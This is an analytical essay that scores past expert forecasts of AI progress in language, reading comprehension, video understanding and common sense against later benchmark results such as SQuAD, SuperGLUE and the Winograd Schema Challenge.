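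A strict judge could also improve the experts' score. For the two searchable kinds of question, the survey required the machine to find its answers on the internet. Alexander credits ChatGPT with these tasks, but at its release ChatGPT could not search the web and answered from what it had learned in training. If both tasks count as not achieved by February 2023, and the essay and translation still count as not achieved, the language score improves to 0.18.

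Part of this sensitivity comes from the rounding. The median respondent gave the essay a 10% chance after two years and a 50% chance after seven, so a forecast of 10% at 5.5 years is too low. A straight line between the two points gives 38%. Interpolating this way for all eleven tasks gives a score of 0.26 with Levermore's verdicts and 0.28 with the essay changed to true, a much smaller increase than from 0.25 to 0.32. The interpolated scores are fairer, but they are still no better than the score from forecasting 50% for every task.

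Scorers also disagree about tasks outside language. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as achieved in March 2020 by DeepMind's Agent57. Three years later, Levermore and Alexander both marked it as not yet done. The paper also notes that several language tasks might have been feasible by early 2022, but that its authors knew of no one who had tested recent models on them.

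### Two ways of asking the same thing

The scores so far are based on the respondents who named years, and those who gave percentages were often much more cautious. For the school essay, the median answer was a 50% chance within seven years among the 20 people who named years, but only a 25% chance within ten years among the 22 others who gave percentages. For phone banking, the people who named years expected a 90% chance by 2026, while those who gave percentages put it at 40%.

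Researchers call this a framing effect. It appears in seven of the eleven language tasks. Two tasks show no difference at ten years, and in the other two (transcription and the newly discovered language) the people who gave percentages were more optimistic. AI Impacts says that asking for percentages consistently produces later forecasts. Levermore checked ten of the 32 tasks and disputes "consistently". The language tasks support his objection, although the tendency is clear. The effect also appeared when the survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years gave this a 50% chance of happening within 40 years, while those who gave percentages gave it a 30% chance.

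With only 15 to 25 people in most of these groups, chance could explain the gap on any single task, but it can't easily explain why the same tendency appeared across so many questions and again in the 2019 survey. Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up as they answered. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 American poll, more of whom supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. That change in wording could sway only people without firm views. Many of the experts had built vision programs or robot arms and had perhaps never considered when a machine would write a history essay.

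Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two. This affects the survey's most admired prediction. Alexander was astonished that the experts had named 2023 for the school essay, the year he thinks AI managed it. But that date comes from only half of the respondents. The paper's summary, which combines both halves, gives 2026. By that figure the experts were three years too late, which is still a respectable forecast.

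The respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Among the 12 who estimated the chance of AI writing a best-selling novel within ten years, the median was 1%, but at least one said 70%.

### The answers that fell due in 2026

The ten-year period for the "within ten years" percentages ended in May and June 2026, and these forecasts can be scored without rounding. Six tasks count as successes and the novel as a failure. Four tasks are uncertain, so the table below scores the forecasts three times. The middle row uses the likelier verdict for each uncertain task, which makes everything feasible except the novel and the newly discovered language. The last column scores the respondents who named years, using Levermore's rounding at ten years.

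| Verdict on the four uncertain tasks | Tasks feasible, out of 11 | Score of those who gave percentages | Score of those who named years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false | 6 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| All true except the newly discovered language | 9 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| All true | 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The people who gave percentages were too pessimistic on any of these readings. Their eleven median answers add up to 4.2, so they should have expected about four of the tasks to be feasible, and at least six are. Their best confident forecast was for the novel. Their worst was for the school essay, which they gave a 25% chance, and language models were writing such essays about seven years later.

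The people who named years expected about 5.5 tasks, which is closer. They also score much better on the likeliest set of verdicts, mainly because they were nearly sure that phone banking would become feasible. If it has not, their advantage disappears. This survey is therefore not enough to conclude that asking for years gives better forecasts, even though the more optimistic half was probably nearer the truth in this case.

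The verdicts of "false" are provisional for about another six months, because under the survey's definition of "feasible", a task that was feasible in mid-2026 could take a laboratory until mid-2027 to build and demonstrate.

### Whether the 2016 experts were lucky

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with identically worded questions. According to Alexander, 17% of the people she contacted replied, and about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. If the 2016 experts had done well because researchers understand how fast their field is moving, the 2022 experts should have done at least as well. They were six years closer to the events and had seen GPT-3.

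The experts did far worse in the 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after it closed, and the judges Alexander cites ruled that ChatGPT could do five of the tasks. The experts had expected those tasks to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Three of the five appear to be the question-answering tasks. The median forecasts for these were 2026 or 2027 for plain factual questions, 2027 for open-ended ones and 2032 for those without a definite answer. Strictly, the right answer for all five was zero years, because under the survey's definition a task was already feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, and OpenAI was about to do so.

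By June 2023, AI had performed nine tasks sooner than the experts surveyed in 2022 expected. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. AI had already done some of them before the survey began. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so doubted their own knowledge. That explanation doesn't apply to the tasks that ChatGPT performed, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen a system do them.

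Alexander suspects that many respondents, whatever the year, give a waiting time that sounds reasonable: a few years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a middling one, and about fifty for a hard one. Someone who did this in 2016 would predict a middling task for the early or mid-2020s and look well informed if it arrived in 2022, while someone who did the same in 2022 would say 2030 and look foolish.

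Forecast dates would have moved six years later between the surveys if experts always gave the same waiting time, and would not have moved if they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift across the 32 tasks was three years later, halfway between the two. For the eleven language tasks it was two years, but individual shifts varied a lot. Answering questions without definite answers was forecast to be ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. But the forecast date for the novel moved 14 years earlier, so respondents had taken some account of progress in language models.

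The 2016 answers support Alexander's suspicion. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the people who named years gave a median of exactly ten years for an even chance that AI could do the task. Those 15 include transcribing speech in a noisy room, composing a hit song, assembling any Lego set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Careful study of each problem seems unlikely to produce the same round, noncommittal figure so often.

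Luck only partly explains the good overall score from 2016. Shuffling the forecasts made them clearly worse, and the experts were right that writing a best-selling novel would take longer than answering a factual question. In 2022, however, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which experts expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. The 2022 errors are also less independent than they look, because one product accounted for five of the nine surprises. Even so, the 2016 score is weak evidence that researchers could time progress in language, because reasonable-sounding waiting times happened to suit a period in which the middling tasks were about six years away.

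### The 2019 survey and one forecaster's lists

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and six colleagues ran another in late 2019, a year after Google released BERT. *Forecasting AI Progress* analyses forecasts from 296 researchers. Respondents predicted when each task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, which makes their answers easier to check. The new condition is also stricter, so a date earlier than the one from 2016 must reflect greater optimism, but a later date might reflect only the change in condition.

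To compare the surveys, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 median years by a new method. Between the surveys, the median year became earlier for transcription (from 2026 to 2024) and reading aloud (from 2025 to 2024), but later for phone banking (from 2022 to 2025) and ordinary translation (from 2024 to 2025). These changes were modest, given that pretraining had begun to transform the field during that period. The transcription forecast was still two or three years later than the date Alexander assigns to transcription.

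The exception was the best-selling novel, whose median forecast moved from 2058 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT and similar models may have been the reason, but only 27 people answered this question in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the difference was not statistically significant. The essay forecasts can't be compared because the 2019 version asked for ten pages at college standard. The 2019 survey also dropped all three question-answering tasks, so it doesn't show whether BERT had changed researchers' forecasts for those.

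The people who answered in both years did not become more optimistic. Ten of them forecast ordinary translation, and their median year moved from 2023 to 2029 in a little over three years. Ten people are too few to prove anything, and some of the shift may come from the stricter condition, but it fits the habit Alexander describes.

Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and how predictable AI progress is, made public forecasts with percentages and later scored them himself. In January 2017, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of that year, meaning better-than-human results on most recognised benchmarks, such as seven out of ten suggested by experts. He also gave a 95% chance that AI would still fall short of human level by then, including that it would lack "fluent all-purpose natural language".

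A year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) counted the speech forecast as false and the human-level one as true, though he called the latter a "freebie". His Brier score over twelve forecasts, most of them about games, was 0.22. He judged the speech forecast strictly. His original condition concerned benchmarks, and he conceded that laboratories had claimed superhuman results on some more of them during the year. But instead of asking experts to name ten benchmarks, as he had proposed, he judged the forecast by whether machines could cope with noise, accents and several people talking at once.

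While the surveys were too pessimistic about language, Brundage's wrong forecasts were all too optimistic. He pointed out that this was partly because several of his forecasts set a minimum for progress but no maximum, so they could only be wrong by being too high. He attributed the error in his speech forecast to not knowing the field well and relying on an expert who was enthusiastic about it. His forecasts for Atari games, which he made by extending the trend in published scores, were more accurate. In 2017 he had suggested doing the same for language tasks but added that he was less familiar with them.

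## Reading comprehension: texts, stories and videos

None of the eleven language tasks in the 2016 survey involved following a story and answering questions about it. Most predictions about that ability come from researchers who released new benchmarks and said how hard they expected them to be. Two more date from 2014, when Hinton and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, each said what a machine ought to be able to do with a video.

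Releasing a benchmark is an implicit forecast that it will stay hard for a while, because people don't usually spend months writing test items they expect programs to master soon. But builders rarely say how long they expect a test to stay hard, so the most informative figure is how long it actually stayed hard.

### The first reading tests

Weston and colleagues presented the twenty skills tested by their toy stories, a benchmark called bAbI, as prerequisites for understanding language. They thought a program that failed one would probably fail on real text too, but a program that passed them all might still be far from understanding language. In December 2016, less than two years later, Mikael Henaff, Weston and others reported a network that passed all twenty after learning from 10,000 examples per skill, ten times as many as in the original experiments.

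Hermann and colleagues expected their news queries to challenge researchers for longer, because many of the queries needed inferences that their own networks could not make. A year later, Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning went through 100 of the queries by hand and judged about a quarter of them too ambiguous or garbled to answer reliably. Their program got more than 72% right on the full test, which they believed was close to the highest score possible. No one had yet shown that a program could read a news article as well as a person.

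### SQuAD and the crossing of January 2018

Pranav Rajpurkar and three colleagues at Stanford released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) in June 2016. Crowd workers wrote its more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a run of words in the paragraph. The team called the dataset a good challenge for future research because people scored 86.8% and their best program only 51.0%.

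Those percentages are F1 scores, which give partial credit. One SQuAD question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the reference answer is "within a cloud". If a program answers "ice crystals within a cloud", the scorer ignores "a" in both answers and counts four words in the program's. Two of those four are in the reference answer, so the program's precision is 2/4. Its answer includes both of the reference answer's words, so its recall is 2/2.

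F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

This answer scores zero on SQuAD's other measure, exact match. When several people have answered a question, the program gets its highest score against any of their answers. The final result is the average over all questions.

People lose points in the same way. Rajpurkar's team calculated the human baseline by scoring one person's answers against other people's, and most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The baseline therefore partly measures whether people agree on where an answer starts and stops. A program can learn the usual convention from 100,000 examples, an advantage that has little to do with reading.

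In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored 82.7% and 82.4% on exact match, just above the 82.3% that the SQuAD leaderboard then listed for people. Some news outlets reported that machines could now read better than humans. But on F1, both programs scored about 88.5%, while people scored 91.2%. Programs passed the human F1 score only in the autumn of 2018, when BERT reached 93.2%. The original SQuAD paper had reported lower human scores, 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, which programs had beaten by the end of 2017. The date when programs passed people could therefore be anywhere from late 2017 to October 2018, depending on the metric and the human score used.

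Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had helped create SQuAD, had already found a serious weakness in such programs. In a July 2017 experiment, they added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They took the question, swapped its names and numbers for similar ones, invented a false answer, and turned the result into a statement. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph said it was John Elway. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. This didn't contradict the paragraph, but a program that had answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

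The average F1 score of sixteen published programs fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, from about 93% to 80%, partly because the experiment counted the worst result among several versions of the added sentence. The experiment did not test the newer programs of January 2018. But the sixteen programs it tested had earned good scores largely by looking for a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question, and SQuAD could not distinguish this from reading. The January 2018 scores are therefore weak evidence that machines had matched people at reading comprehension, although they are good evidence that machines had done so on SQuAD.

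Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang responded in June 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that their accompanying paragraphs do not answer, so programs had to recognise when to give no answer. Programs passed the human score on this version after nine months.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues released in April 2018, averages a program's scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It had no human baseline until early 2019, when Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated one at 87.1 by giving people brief instructions and a few examples of each task. Programs passed that score in June, and by July the best score was 88.4, although that program beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

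Wang and colleagues had already prepared a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They chose eight tasks that were beyond the best programs of the day but most college-educated English speakers could do. People scored 89.8, and the strongest version of BERT the team tried scored 71.5. Google's T5 model scored 88.9 that October, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score around the start of 2021.

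The last column of the table shows the error if the builders had expected their tests to stay hard for five years. The five-year period is an assumption, taken from Hinton's video forecast. A positive error means that machines succeeded sooner.

| Test and standard | Released | Machines reached the standard | Wait in years | Error against a five-year expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, all twenty skills | February 2015 | December 2016 | 1.8 | +3.2 |
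| News queries, estimated ceiling | June 2015 | June 2016 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| SQuAD, human exact match | June 2016 | January 2018 | 1.6 | +3.4 |
| SQuAD, human F1 | June 2016 | Autumn 2018 | 2.3 | +2.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, human F1 | June 2018 | March 2019 | 0.8 | +4.2 |
| GLUE, human average | April 2018 | June 2019 | 1.2 | +3.8 |
| SuperGLUE, human average | May 2019 | January 2021 | 1.7 | +3.3 |

GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 came out a few months before BERT, so their designers had not yet seen what it could do. BERT beat SWAG, a common-sense test from the same summer, even faster. SuperGLUE's designers had seen what pretraining could do and chose their tasks accordingly, yet SuperGLUE lasted only about six months longer than GLUE. Well-known benchmarks attract the most effort, though, so these tests probably lasted less time than a typical one would.

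### Hinton's five years

Hinton made his video forecast in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2014 (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014). According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, he expected the understanding of videos and text to be the most exciting area of the next five years. He would be disappointed if by the end of that period, in November 2019, no system could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". That is a weaker claim than predicting that such a system would exist, but it implies that he thought it reasonable to expect one.

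Whether Hinton's hope came true on time depends on what counts as telling a story. By 2015, research programs could describe a YouTube clip of a few seconds in one sentence, such as "a man is playing a guitar." By 2017, others could pick out several events in a video of a minute or two and write a sentence about each. If a list of events counts as a story, his hope came true on time.

A story normally connects the events and explains why they happened, and no system in 2019 could do that for an arbitrary video. Halfway through the five years, the journalist John Pavlus, in a sidebar to Marcus's *Am I Human?* (2017), still placed explaining the contents of a video narrative "in the realm of sci-fi". The first convincing demonstration came in February 2024, when Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model following the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. On this criterion, which fits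 Hinton's words best, he allowed five years for something that took a little over nine, an error of about −4 years.

Google selected its example, and models of that generation were still unreliable on ordinary YouTube videos. The Decoder's *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle* describes a test on clips in which something unexpected happens. GPT-4o and other models often misread the surprise and, unlike people, rarely revised their first impression. If the forecast requires a machine to tell the story as dependably as a person does, it will probably still be unmet in late 2026, and the error would be at least −7 years.

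### Marcus's comprehension challenge

In June 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old, fooled a third of the judges in a version of the Turing test. Marcus thought this revealed more about the judges than about the machine. He proposed in The New Yorker that researchers instead build a program that could watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the main character of *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. Slashdot's *Replacing the Turing Test* quotes his view that no existing program, Watson included, came close. He explained in NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the program would have to work out each character's motives and conflicts as the episode went on.

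Marcus didn't say when a machine would manage this, and three years later he wrote that "nobody knows" when machines will pass this and other proposed tests. He did give NPR a timeline for something more ambitious, intelligent machines that people could really interact with, as in the film *Her*. He didn't expect them within 20 years and thought they might take 40 or 50. OpenAI demonstrated fluent spoken conversation in May 2024, ten years before his earliest date, but the forecast is still open if the machine must also understand its user as the one in the film does. In that case, the outcome depends on what counts as real understanding.

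Praveen Paritosh and Marcus turned the challenge into a more precise test in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (2016). They imagine giving a program a spy thriller so new that nobody has published a summary. The program should be able to answer who leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow, and how the story makes the reader feel. They argue that a test should cover everything people would expect other people to learn or infer from the story.

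They proposed generating the questions with a three-player game. A reader and a judge have the story, but a guesser never sees it. In each round, the reader or the guesser asks a question and both answer it. The judge, who doesn't know which answer is whose, tries to pick the reader's. All the answers then go on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser gradually learns the story. When the judge can no longer tell the reader from the guesser, the whiteboard should contain everything that matters in the story. The test would consist of pooled and edited questions from many games.

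About a decade after proposing his comprehension test, Marcus wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that nobody had ever fully built it. He estimated that it would cost $25 million to $50 million. Writing the questions would take a lot of work, and scoring the answers even more. The organisers would also have to keep updating the questions, because reviews and analyses of a popular programme appear online within hours, and would need security to ensure the machine had no advantage over a first-time viewer. He was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. He also doubted that Gemini could take in a full episode of *The Simpsons*, although Google had by then shown it handling a film about twice that length.

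Marcus's later versions of the challenge are stricter than the one from 2014. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he specified that the films must be new and not in the training data. This is a fair clarification of the original challenge, because a model that has read about a film can answer questions about it without watching it.

### Films and television in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have built similar but smaller tests, which confirm that prior knowledge is a problem. *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) contains 868 pairs of statements about 53 full-length films. Each pair has a true statement and a slightly altered false version. A model is given the statements separately and earns credit only if it classifies both correctly, so guessing gives 25%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.7% when given only a film's title and year, but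 37.2% when given pictures from the film without any dialogue.

Given still frames and subtitles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6%. People who had watched the film once, without taking notes, scored 84.1%. Part of the gap is due to the model receiving only 120 frames per film, roughly one every 44 seconds, and no sound.

Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, came closer to having a model watch a film. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 old Hollywood films, such as why a murderer did not leave the scene immediately and whether the audience notices someone entering a room before the characters do. They asked three leading models to answer from the film's title and year alone, then removed enough questions to bring the models' scores down to about 25%, the level of guessing. Gemini 3 Flash then scored 61.1% with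 the full video and soundtrack, 48.1% with only a transcript of the dialogue, and 39.3% with 256 silent frames.

People scored 82.0% on a sample of the questions, and some of their mistakes came from questions with more than one defensible answer. The comparison slightly favors the people. They could rewatch scenes, and they apparently answered questions from the set before the easily guessed ones were removed. They were also members of the research team, as were the viewers in the study by Zaranis and colleagues, and ordinary viewers might do worse. The other closed models that Bamman and colleagues tested on the films' content, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also small versions.

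How the questions are written affects the score at least as much as which model answers them. The same Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.0% in *StoryVideoQA* (2026), where a program generated the questions. Zaranis and colleagues had warned that such questions are easier for models. Someone judging the video challenge could therefore call it almost met or clearly unmet, depending on which of two tests from the same summer they used.

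*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of episodes for which a model answers every question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 61.2% of 129 questions about a television comedy right, but answered all of them correctly for only one episode out of 20. The second figure adds little to the first. With an average of 6.45 questions per episode, a model whose errors fell at random would have a perfect score on about 0.612^6.45 = 4% of episodes, or roughly one in 20. By the same calculation, a person who got 90% of the questions right would have a perfect score on only about half of the episodes.

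Newer models have narrowed the gap on some material. *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on long clinical videos, and the best model on each part scored 7 to 12 percentage points below human raters. These videos have no plot, however. *DataVista* (2026) used videos that present data as a story. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.5% overall, compared with 91.7% for people, and 59.4% on the questions about narrative, compared with 86.8% for people.

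Whole series are harder still. In *SagaQA*, Pennec, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about an American soap opera that require connecting events across 20 one-hour episodes. They consider long shows too large for a model to process at once, so their programs search for relevant segments and combine the results. The best program identified the right episodes with an F1 score of only 41%, but it used a fairly small open model, and the study gives no human score for comparison. *4DMemory* (2026) tested more recent models with software for storing and searching information from the video. Four of them scored 100% on 24 questions about an entire series, while GPT-5.6 scored 12.5%. One of the four scored only 22% on questions about single episodes, so the results probably depend heavily on how well each model worked with the software.

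### Dating the result

Machines met Marcus's challenge in 2024, about ten years after he issued it, if answering some questions about an arbitrary video is enough. If they have to match human viewers on films they know nothing about, the evidence up to October 2026 suggests they have not met it. None of these tests included the strongest models of December 2026, so that judgement could already be out of date. Either way, the challenge has stayed hard far longer than any benchmark in the table, partly because nobody built the full test and laboratories therefore had no score to improve.

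The written half of the challenge is closer to settled, though the evidence is thinner. In 2024, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested models on pairs of true and false statements about recent novels. GPT-4o judged both statements correctly in 55.8% of the pairs, compared with about 97% for human readers. Models have improved greatly since then. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that by the end of 2025 AI could "perhaps" read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.

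By then Marcus had put dates on his predictions. The Next Web (2022) reports that he predicted AI in 2029 would still be unable to say accurately what is going on in a film or to answer questions about a novel reliably. If Taylor is right, the prediction about novels was at least three years too pessimistic. The one about films could still come true.

Both tasks are also part of a bet that Marcus and Brundage announced in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Given a film it has not seen or read reviews of, the system has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the story without inventing anything. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel both men accept.

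## Common sense

To follow a film, viewers rely on everyday knowledge that no scene states, such as why a thief avoids the front door or what happens to a glass that rolls off a table. Hinton said in November 2014 that he hoped for a program that could tell the story of a video. Six months later, a newspaper reported that he expected computers to have this kind of knowledge within a decade, which meant by May 2025.

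### What Hinton said in 2015

The prediction comes from an interview with Hinton in The Guardian, *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), published the day before he spoke at the Royal Society in London. In the first sentence, the reporter paraphrases Hinton as predicting that computers will have developed common sense "within a decade" and that people could be counting them as friends not long afterwards. The reporter later paraphrases him as seeing a plausible path from the software of the day to something approaching a human-like capacity for reasoning and logic, and then quotes him: "Basically, they'll have common sense." None of Hinton's quoted sentences gives a date.

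The wording changed as the story spread. In a blog post summarising the story under the same title, Scapin (2015) wrote that Google's algorithms "could lead to" common sense within a decade. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) attributed the ten-year timeframe to Hinton. He may well have mentioned ten years in a part of the conversation that the reporter didn't quote. A few hours after publication, the Guardian corrected the spelling of Edward Snowden's name but didn't change the timeframe, which is weak evidence that Hinton had not objected to it.

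Hinton based his reasoning on "thought vectors". A network represents each word as a vector, which is a position in a space of meanings. The positions start out random, and training on translated sentences adjusts them until they reflect how people use the words. In Hinton's example, the vector for Paris, minus France, plus Italy, gives Rome. A sentence is a path through these positions. The network condenses the path into a single list of numbers, the thought vector, from which it can produce a French sentence. BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes the Royal Society talk, in which he spoke of "a vector that captures the meaning of the sentence". A document would become a sequence of such vectors, and he thought a program could learn natural reasoning from many of these sequences.

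This forecast of the method was about half right. Most of machines' knowledge of everyday life did come from adjusting numbers in response to text, not from hand-written rules. But language models learn to predict the next word rather than the next thought, and the transformer does not condense a sentence into one vector.

### The case against learning it from text

Levesque, Davis and Marcus doubted that statistics drawn from text would be enough. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) asked what we learn when simple tricks produce a convincing imitation of intelligent behaviour. He thought the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself and what it depends on. He later argued, in a *Nautilus* excerpt from his book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, that a learner that masters the most common cases first and then slightly less common ones may never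 reach the very rare ones, which still matter because there are so many of them.

Davis and Marcus made the same argument about language in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone understands "moldy blueberry soda" at once, yet a Google search in June 2015 found no instance of the phrase. A robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but people rarely write this down. Davis and Marcus expected progress to be quick up to a mediocre level and then to get slower and slower.

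Davis and Marcus also looked at programs that gathered facts from the web. One program, NELL, had collected 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem". Another, when queried about what is located in wood, returned a cemetery and a law review, because it did not distinguish wood the material from woods with trees. They found it remarkable that matching patterns of words had achieved so much, but thought such programs "unlikely to suffice" for common-sense reasoning.

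Taken literally, that forecast was correct, since none of those programs led to common sense. The argument from rare events was meant to apply more broadly, and it has held up less well. It is strongest against a system that needs each fact to be written down already. Davis and Marcus conceded in a footnote that an intelligent robot would infer the cockroach fact when needed, but they thought this would require someone to describe the underlying knowledge and build a powerful inference engine. Pretrained networks now answer many questions of this kind without such a description or engine.

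### The trophy and the suitcase

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gave the dispute an unusually clear test by turning Winograd's sentences about the council and the demonstrators into a general format. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun whose meaning changes with those words. The paper's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase.

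A program gets only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any shortcut that ignores the changed word does no better on average than guessing. For example, a program that always chooses the nearest noun would give the same answer to both sentences and be right about exactly one of them, so its expected score is 50%.

The designers also wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", so that simply counting words in a large collection of text would not reveal the answer. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, they replaced the racing car with a delivery truck, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. They argued that without such clues, access to a large body of English text would probably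 not help much, as long as nobody had posted the answers online. For the schema about the demonstrators, they called it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of the words could switch the answer.

Levesque and colleagues thought the most likely route to success was to write down knowledge in a formal language and build procedures for reasoning with it. They added that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

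Their argument was sound for the statistics that a search engine offers, but a language model can use the whole sentence. It assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = Π p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

To solve the schema, a program replaces "it" first with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version with the higher probability under a language model. The model can learn which continuation is more likely from other sentences about things that do or don't fit, so its training text doesn't need to contain this sentence or anything close to it.

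### The 2016 competition

The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that could pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, held in New York on 11 July 2016. Because good schemas are hard to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, many of them from books. One was "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." A program needed at least 90% to reach the second round, which would have used real schemas.

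*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) lists six systems from four entrants, with scores from 32% to 48%. After the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input, two systems, both from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, rose to 58%. The second round never took place. The organisers report in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* that 21 people had agreed with the intended answers 91% of the time.

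Random answers would have scored 44%, because some problems had more than two options. If six programs had guessed at random, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance of at least one reaching 58%, so even the best result was weak evidence of any ability. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

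Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that he didn't think anybody would pass the next contest, planned for February 2018. That contest never ran, but the best scores published in 2018 were far below the pass mark, so he was right. He also said that a winning program would have demonstrated a significant amount of everyday common-sense knowledge. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz went further in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, where they expected the knowledge in such a program to support planning, diagnosis and understanding stories.

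### How the challenge fell

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collected the later scores. Three of its five authors, Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern, had expected the test to resist statistical methods. The scores below are for the 273 published sentences that most researchers used.

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with knowledge from web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
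| Recurrent language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with extra training on pronouns | May 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained BERT), with training on WinoGrande | November 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no training on the task | 2020 | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas and 86.5% in a less well documented study that used the full set. Programs had therefore reached roughly human scores by the end of 2019, little more than three years after the contest.

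The approach that Levesque and colleagues had favoured did much worse, and a 2019 experiment suggests that the problem lay in translating English into logic, not in the reasoning. A reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software did the translating, the same program solved fewer than half.

Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 published schemas were flawed because they could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs, not trees. This flaw can't explain much of the result, though, because even if the RoBERTa program got all 37 right, it still got about 89% of the others right.

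Yanai Elazar and colleagues raised more serious objections. They attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and training data that contained relevant knowledge or even the answers. When they corrected for these problems, scores dropped significantly. The test's designers had required that the answers not be on the web, yet they had published their own collection there. But leaked answers can't fully explain the high scores. In June 2019 a program scored 89.0%, compared with about 96% for people, on the GLUE benchmark's version of the task, whose test sentences came from an unreleased collection.

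Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to rebuild the challenge on a larger scale with WinoGrande. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and discarded the sentences that these classifiers solved most easily. They repeated this process until about 12,000 sentences remained. People scored 94%. The best program in the original paper scored 79.1%, and another reached 91.3% in 2021.

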